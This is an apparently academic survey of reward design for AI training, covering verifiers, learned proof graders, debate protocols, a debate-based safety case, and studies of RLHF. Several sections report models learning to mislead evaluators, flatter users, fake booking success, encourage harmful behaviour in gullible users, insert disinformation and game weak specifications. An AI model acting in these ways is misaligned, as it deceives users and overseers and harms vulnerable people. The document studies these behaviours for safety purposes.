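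People still have to decide what to prove and translate it into formal language, and the checker cannot verify that they did so correctly. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this requirement. They should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The empty-list program would be much easier for a model trained on this reward to produce than a sorting algorithm.

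*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a language model with rewards from program verifiers, which check code against a formal specification and need less step-by-step guidance than Lean. The training method freezes the specification because a model that could edit it might weaken it until any code passed. A separate audit of the submitted code can overrule the verifier. Freezing the specification doesn't correct errors that were there from the start.

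### Learning to grade informal proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and no fixed program can check such proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to grade them. The grader lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the grader received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$ for giving score $s'$ when the experts gave $s$.

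The grader could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the first grader's reports, as judged by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate.

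They then trained a proof writer with the grader as its reward model. The writer also assesses its own proof, and its reward, if it follows the required format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate and well justified the self-assessment is. If the grader spots a fatal flaw, a writer who has admitted it gets 0.24 and one who claimed a perfect proof gets nothing.

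If the grader misses the flaw and gives the proof full marks, the writer gets a reward of 1 for the false claim and only 0.76 for admitting the flaw. If an accurate self-assessment otherwise gets full marks, the incentive to be honest depends on the grader's accuracy, because admitting the flaw has the higher expected reward only when the grader would catch it more than half the time.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader needs new examples. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with an automatic procedure. The grader examined each proof many times, and the second grader checked any flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if the second grader confirmed enough of these reports, and a score of 1 if no examination found a genuine flaw. The researchers say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

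The final system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it wrote many proofs and revised them until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the system's own grading. These results show that a learned grader can be a very good source of reward, at least for competition problems.

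They don't make the grader sound, however. Ten rounds of the graph test are convincing because each uses a new coin toss, so every round has the same chance of exposing a cheat. The 64 examinations all come from one model, which also wrote the proof. They will almost certainly find a flaw that the model misses half the time at random, but the proof will pass all 64 if its flaw is of a kind the model can't detect.

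Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study what a learned grader can guarantee when it checks reasoning step by step. They count soundness errors, where the grader accepts a bad step, separately from completeness errors, where it rejects a good one. Completeness errors usually do less harm, because the writer can try again. Suppose a writer gets each next step right only 10% of the time. With a perfect grader and up to 50 attempts per step, it completes a 20-step solution about 90% of the time, compared with once in $10^{20}$ tries without a grader.

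Real graders make mistakes, and their verdicts affect what the writer produces next, so a grader trained on old examples may encounter errors it has never seen. Balcan and colleagues prove limits on the number of mistakes that hold for any sequence of solutions, including ones chosen to mislead the grader. In some of their examples, allowing one soundness error instead of none removes an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors. In the basic version of their method, the grader learns after each solution where the first faulty step was, which normally requires an expert. To improve a writer without an expert, the method instead needs a small, complete set of correct solutions to each training problem.

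## Rewards from a judge who hears two competing AI systems

A verifier working alone has to find the faulty step in an argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes rewarding a second AI system for finding it. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum.

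Suppose two AI debaters are asked where a user should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not everything that could be said about either place. But if both debaters chose their best replies, it is evidence about the arguments the judge didn't hear, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. If the first debater switches to Hawaii halfway through, it should lose because it has abandoned its original answer.

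Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but two systems could then do well by telling consistent lies. They also suggested a graded score, $a$ between −1 and 1 for one debater and $-a$ for the other, to discourage gambling. Suppose a debater who is behind can accept a narrow loss, scored −0.2, or try a misleading argument that has a 40% chance of a narrow win (0.1) and a 60% chance of a heavy loss (−0.9). If every win scores 1 and every loss −1, the misleading argument is better, because it averages −0.2 and accepting the loss scores −1. With graded scores, the misleading argument averages −0.5, which is worse than the −0.2 for accepting the loss.

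### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose two systems dispute the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true sum is 5,000, but the first system claims it is 5,007. The judge can look up any single entry and add two numbers, but does not have time to add up the whole list.

1. The first debater states a total for each half of the list. The two totals must add up to 5,007, so at least one is false.
2. The second debater picks a half whose total it disputes.
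3. They repeat this with the chosen half, then with half of that, and so on.

After ten rounds, only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. If the second debater picked a false total each time, the first debater's claim about that number is false. If the first debater had given the correct sum and totals, the second would have had no false total to pick and would have lost.

A judge who checked one entry at random would miss a single wrong entry 1,023 times out of 1,024. Irving and colleagues use the halving method to count the primes below a number so large that no one could read the full list.

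### What debate can settle in theory

To see how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements $x_0, x_1, \dots$ and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". With perfect play, the first debater can get a "yes" exactly when

$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

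In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. If there is only one statement, the judge is checking a written proof, and debate covers the class NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE.

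The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. For real systems, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only trials with real judges can test. They hope, but don't prove, that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) fairly criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formally analysing it.

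### Why human judgement may require a second debater

A single prover can convince a fast verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, so DEBATE = PSPACE alone is no reason to train a second system. The reason to train one is that developers can consult human judgement but can't write it down as a program. Complexity theorists model such a source as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle.

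The single-prover theorem, IP = PSPACE, does not relativise. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "$x$ and $y$" becomes the product $xy$. The verifier then tests the resulting formula at random numbers, such as 7 or 512. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but the question has no answer if a 7 replaces one of the zeros and ones that encode the clause. The debate theorem relativises because the judge only has to consider statements that the debaters could make.

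Suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among 1,024 human judgements is odd. A lone prover can reverse the conclusion by misreporting one answer. A verifier who repeats 100 of the questions at random has about a 10% chance of noticing the false answer. In a debate, the opponent can point the verifier straight to it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving has worked, considers relativisation necessary for any interactive-proof result relevant to AI safety. This requirement is reasonable where people supply the verdicts, but too strict for claims that a program can check, such as proofs in Lean. Meeting it is also not enough, because these theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct and so offer no protection against a judge who makes systematic mistakes.

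### Flaws that nobody can find

In the dispute over the sum, the honest debater could work out which half was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes described cases where it can't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that both debaters know one part is false, but neither can tell which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate how a dishonest debater can hide an error, using a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this claim into two statements, that no factor lies in the lower half of the possible range and that none lies in the upper half. To know which statement is false, the opponent would have to find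 a factor, and no fast method for that is known. If the opponent has an even chance of guessing correctly in each round, its chance of guessing correctly in 100 rounds in a row is less than one in $10^{30}$.

In this example the judge could run the quick test. The problem is more serious when the debaters' confidence comes from experience that the judge can't check. The judge could let the opponent win just for claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere, but that claim would defeat sound arguments too. The result DEBATE = PSPACE avoids the problem only by assuming that the honest debater has enough computing power to find the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may well discover them in training.

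### Writing out the whole argument

An earlier response to the problem was to stop debaters from splitting claims this way. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out its entire argument, the second names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument is short enough to write out, an honest opponent can find a bad step by going through it.

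In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater provably needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The name refers to this efficiency for both debater and judge.

The method allows for disagreement among people. Suppose two debaters are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the second objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and the first debater wins if the share who say it does is close enough to three quarters.

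Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if every judgement's probability is off by at most $\delta$, the conclusion's probability is off by less than $K\delta$, for some number $K$. The number of human judgements grows as $K^2$. With $K = 1$, the protocol as written needs about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, so the theorem shows how the number of judgements grows but doesn't make that number practical.

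The main drawback of this method is that the system has to write everything out. A coding system, for example, would have to document why each part of a program works before anyone had questioned it. Some true claims have no justification short enough to write down, so the method cannot reward a system for making them.

### Rewarding a prover for finding wrong estimates

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, again allows the prover to split its claim into subclaims but gives its opponent, the estimator, an easier task. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high ($a = -1$), too low ($a = 1$) or about right ($a = 0$).

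If the estimator gave the claim under examination a probability of $\hat p$, the prover's reward for the round is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(z - \hat p),$$

and the estimator's reward is minus this amount. The number $k$ counts down to 0 as the debate proceeds, and $\rho$ is a constant explained below. In all but the last round, $z$ is 1 or 0 according to whether the claim comes out true in a random draw from the estimator's own probabilities for its subclaims. In the last round, the human judge supplies $z$. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if a draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

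Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Before the weighting by $\rho^{-k}$, a prover that says "too high" receives an average reward of 0.3, while saying "too low" would give it −0.3.

Hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says its probability is too low, and the judge checks the subclaim. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

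Unfortunately, the estimator can do the same to a true claim. Suppose a sound argument needs all ten of its subclaims, and the estimator says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but its probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so the prover earns little for exposing the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

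$$P(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An estimator that is wrong about the conclusion must then be wrong about some subclaim by at least $1/\rho$ times that error. When an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

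In a debate $d$ levels deep, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a good enough estimator, a prover's average reward is at most $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times its share of correct answers, plus a small error. Training needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates to detect the difference. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for $\rho = 4$ and 100,000 for $\rho = 10$.

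The guarantee has weak points. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof also constructs the estimator from the true answers, which developers don't have, so training would have to find an equally good estimator without them. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error.

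A true claim loses the debate if every argument for it is unstable. Mathematical claims are likely to lose this way, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they suggest that Lean could check mathematical subclaims while debate handles questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Doing without the second debater

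Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Developers can largely meet the first condition by having one model play both sides. The second is harder to defend because it depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell. Obfuscated arguments are a counterexample to that assumption.

Their alternative returns to using a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can work for every task that uses an oracle, but Chen and colleagues show that the approach can work under either of two conditions.

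The first is that the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one version, the prover lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a cryptographic code that prevents later changes. The prover then proves that the conclusion follows from the list, and the verifier checks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries with the oracle. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this takes 200 human judgements, however long the list is. A list with more than 1% wrong answers passes these checks at most 13% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers this probability.

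The second condition is that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so one random check almost always exposes a false list. Developers can put a database into this form, but human judgement is a poor fit because the verifier would again have to ask people about meaningless inputs.

This weakens the case for debate where conclusions tolerate some wrong answers. Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement should tolerate some anyway, since people make mistakes. Prover-estimator debate also needs arguments that hold despite small errors, so a single prover may be enough for many of the questions that suit this form of debate. Debate still has an advantage when every judgement matters, as in the odd-or-even example. The single-prover method needs a description of the whole computation, which rules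 out tasks that people don't know how to do. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the method in practice.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument has four main premises:

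| Premise | Concerns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Training | The agent may avoid trying strategies that would earn more |
| At any such equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | Reward | Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments and biased judges |
| The error rate stays low during use | Training | Developers must keep training the agent on debates while it works |
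| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Deployment | Small errors may add up to sabotage |

Buhl and colleagues defend the premise about the reward by comparing debate with an ideal procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that those answers are mostly true.

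Even the ideal procedure could fail. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will not work but be unable to defend this step by step. A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Questioning separate copies of a debater can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this.

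The premises about training and reward also depend on each other, because the argument needs both a reward that favours correct answers and training that gets close to the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### The booking when a second system can read the log

In the booking example, suppose the chatbot falsely claims that it booked the flight, and a second system can read the log. The second system quotes the line with the error, so the judge has to check only that line. If this exposes the lie with probability $c$, lying earns the chatbot $(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$ on average. If the chatbot instead reports the failure and the second system agrees, the judge has no reason to prefer either, and each earns 0 on average. Honesty therefore earns more on average when $c$ is above one half.

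The log has to be genuine, since a chatbot that could edit it could remove the error. The developer must also reward the second system for winning the debate. If both rewards depended on user satisfaction, neither system would gain by mentioning the error. If the airline's computer reported success and then lost the booking, the log would contain no error to quote, and the judge would probably accept the false claim.

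## Does training exploit the people who give the reward?

A second system that reads the log could expose a false booking message, but most people who rate chatbots have no such help. The dynamic-reward MDP shows that training on approval can reward a model for influencing its evaluators. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the views described so far lead to different expectations.

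If ratings measure a fixed reward, training should mostly repeat and exaggerate mistakes already in the labels, and better-informed raters should largely fix the problem. If the evaluator is part of the environment, a model may also learn to change what people believe, want or do, and to treat easily influenced people differently from others. Both predictions stay the same if win rates replace rewards, because a misled rater's choice still counts as a win. A system playing an assistance game has no reason to seek approval and should mislead people only if its model of them is wrong. Verifiers and debate should limit the problem to false claims that the checking procedure misses.

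The studies below all concern feedback based on approval, so they mainly bear on the first two views. Their evaluators include real people and language models playing users, and one case involves the public using a deployed chatbot.

### Mistakes already in the labels

Reward models can learn to favour features that merely tend to accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of reward models and of language models used as judges.

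Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more often than they matched. Language-model judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The lists may have appeared in better answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the list itself. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

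These errors are inherited, since the human judges read fixed texts and no chatbot had learned to influence them. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra comparisons that labelled the exaggerated versions as worse, which reduced the conflicts from 39.4% to 32.5%. Better data helped, as the measurement view would suggest, but most of the conflicts remained.

### Evaluators with little time

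In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming test.

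Thirty-five freelancers evaluated answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience evaluated programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

Training did not use their verdicts. For QuALITY, the reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of arguments or on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For APPS, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

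Let $R^* = 1$ mean that an output is correct, and $R^{\text{human}} = 1$ that an evaluator accepts it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept:

$$P(R^{\text{human}} = 1 \mid R^* = 0).$$

Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
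|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed every test an evaluator tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

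As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The control is more informative for programming than for QuALITY, because on QuALITY this reward ignored the quality of the argument and so did not train the model to sound convincing. Evaluators often said they were unsure about the QuALITY model's answers.

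### A reward model that could not see the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, as Carroll has argued elsewhere, but object that the study's training setup made this nearly unavoidable.

QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Since neither model could identify the right answer, training could raise the reward only by making the arguments more persuasive.

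Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or the prompt.

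The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage because real evaluators can't check long documents. They added that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the 2024 paper never mentioned withholding the passage.

The critics are right that we can learn little from the QuALITY results about RLHF in which the reward model can see the relevant text. But the results still show that a model trained against a reward model that can't see the passage can learn to fool people who have it in front of them. The critics' retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and because they did not repeat the human part of the study, nobody knows whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than before. That could happen even if the model became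 more accurate overall.

The APPS result holds up better, but the code shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model to test this.

### Choices that people don't remember making

People's feedback can be unstable even when the model isn't misleading them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify choosing it.

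Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), but they may not have adopted the other response each time. In 34.5% of the 200 swaps, their justification described the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they still remembered it. It described the swapped response in 21% and was too vague to classify in 35.5%. Language models did most of this classification.

The experimenter made the swaps, so the study doesn't show a trained model influencing anyone. Ordinary labelling systems also don't swap choices, and they record the label before anyone could ask the labeller to defend it. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

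Such noise is easy to miss. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data, the model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. Halving the average gap between scores for preferred and rejected responses required reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller of two reward models and about 33% for the larger. Reversing labels on close comparisons did far more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones.

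Language models that replace people as judges have a different weakness. Wu told such judges that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the 13 models tested properly, the median model reversed its choice 91.4% of the time. A chatbot that could talk to such a judge might therefore earn reward by arguing with it, but Wu did not train one to do so.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

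Ordinary users differ from paid raters because they talk to the model themselves and reveal things about who they are. Williams and colleagues studied the effect of this with simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | Cannot see that the booking tool failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
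| Advice | Is undecided about doing something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The experiment started with a language model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users, and training then favoured conversations with especially high ratings over those with especially low ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

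In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that those users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. Other differences in the descriptions were enough to produce this effect even when the model wasn't told that the gameable users were gullible.

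A small group can have this effect because the model can change how it treats one group without changing how it treats the other. If $J_g$ and $J_n$ are the average rewards from gameable and other users, the total is

$$J = 0.02\,J_g(\pi_g) + 0.98\,J_n(\pi_n),$$

where $\pi_g$ and $\pi_n$ are the model's behaviour towards each group. Suppose encouraging something harmful earns 1 point more from a gameable user and 1 point less from anyone else. A model that cannot distinguish the groups loses 0.96 points on average by encouraging everybody. One that can tell them apart gains 0.02 by encouraging only the gameable users. The gain is small, but training can still find it.

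Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model before judging it are an exception.

### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety examples during training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. The standard tests also failed to detect the model trained with 2% gameable users, because its scores were the same as before training.

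They also had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn from the borderline cases that remained.

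The main weakness of these results is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. In the advice setting, for instance, users who try the harmful activity have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find and exploit a vulnerability if users have one, but they don't measure how many real people do. An experiment with real users would be expensive and, in settings involving drugs or violence, hard to justify ethically.

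The researchers also looked for manipulation that develops over longer conversations. Training on up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two, so the effect of longer planning remains largely unknown.

### Competing for an audience

Companies and political campaigns also choose messages by how well they work on an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people compared two messages, and training favoured the one most of them preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

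"Extra wins" are percentage points above the 50% expected if training made no difference:

| Task and type of harm | Qwen: extra wins | Qwen: messages with the harm | Llama: extra wins | Llama: messages with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

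The paper's abstract reports that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than an increase of 3 posts in every 100. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

The audience judged the messages alone, so a false claim carried little risk of exposure. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case for a watch. But Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while only about 3 more pitches in every 1,000 were misleading. Misrepresentation therefore explains very little of the gain, which must have come mostly from something else, such as better writing.

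El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that appeal learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people, but El and Zou did not test whether the same was true of the false claims.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in a post the next month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

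Before the release, tests with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. As this case shows, the problem can reach the public, and approval ratings can fail to reveal it. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

### Inherited errors and influence

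A policy influences an evaluator only if its output changes what the evaluator believes, wants or does. It inherits an error if people would have rewarded the behaviour without that influence, or if the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly for reasons the policy didn't cause. Both can happen together, since training with a reward model that overrates confident arguments can teach a chatbot to mislead people with them.

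| Evidence | Evaluators | Inherited error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Real people | Yes | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Real people, who judged only after training | Yes, from flawed rewards | On beliefs about correctness |
| Wu | Real people | Unreliable labels | By the experimenter |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Simulated users | Yes, built into the users | Not needed |
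| Williams and colleagues, booking and advice | Simulated users | Also built in | On beliefs and actions |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences; real people for sales appeal | Likely | Possibly on beliefs |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT's users | Likely | Not shown |

The advice setting most closely matches the dynamic-reward MDP, but its users were simulated. Wen and colleagues have the strongest evidence from real people, but they did not use those people's verdicts in training. None of these studies shows a model changing real people's preferences in a way that increased its reward.

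Training can clearly exploit flaws in feedback, so developers have good reason to distrust rising approval ratings. The stronger claim that training teaches chatbots to change the people who rate them is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from simulations.

### What would settle the question

To settle the narrower dispute about QuALITY, researchers would only need to repeat the human study with models that could read the full passages during training. If the false positive rate still rose, the shortened passages could not fully explain the increase.

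Testing for influence would require real users who agreed to take part, in a setting with low stakes. Researchers could randomly assign them to one of two chatbots. They would retrain the first every week on its own users' ratings, and the second on ratings from independent reviewers who could check the facts. After some months, both groups of users would rate the same set of old responses. If the first chatbot had only learned what its users already liked, the two groups' ratings should be similar. If it had changed its users' standards, they should rate the kinds of response it had learned to produce higher than the second group does.

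The researchers could then show users what really happened, such as the log of a failed booking, and let them revise their ratings. Withdrawing a rating would be a sign that the user had been deceived. If the user's standards stay changed after the correction, the situation would be closer to Bob's case, in which the person knows the facts and still prefers the result.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 2% of users are vulnerable, 1,000 participants would include only about 20 of them, and an average over all participants could easily hide what happened to those 20. The researchers would also have to compare how the chatbot treated people with different backgrounds.

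## Does training reach the equilibrium that the guarantees assume?

Even if nobody could mislead the evaluators, trained policies might not have the properties that the theory guarantees. The guarantees for preference games, prover-verifier games and debate apply to policies at equilibrium, but training only follows gradients, adjusting each policy in whatever direction currently raises its own reward. For a single agent with a fixed reward, small enough steps raise the expected total reward, although they may stop at a local optimum. When two agents learn, a step that helps one changes what the other should do, so there may be no single quantity that keeps rising during training.

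### A spiral away from equilibrium

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the standard example. One player chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$. The other chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. The first player's gradient is $y$ and the second's is $-x$, so simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x.$$

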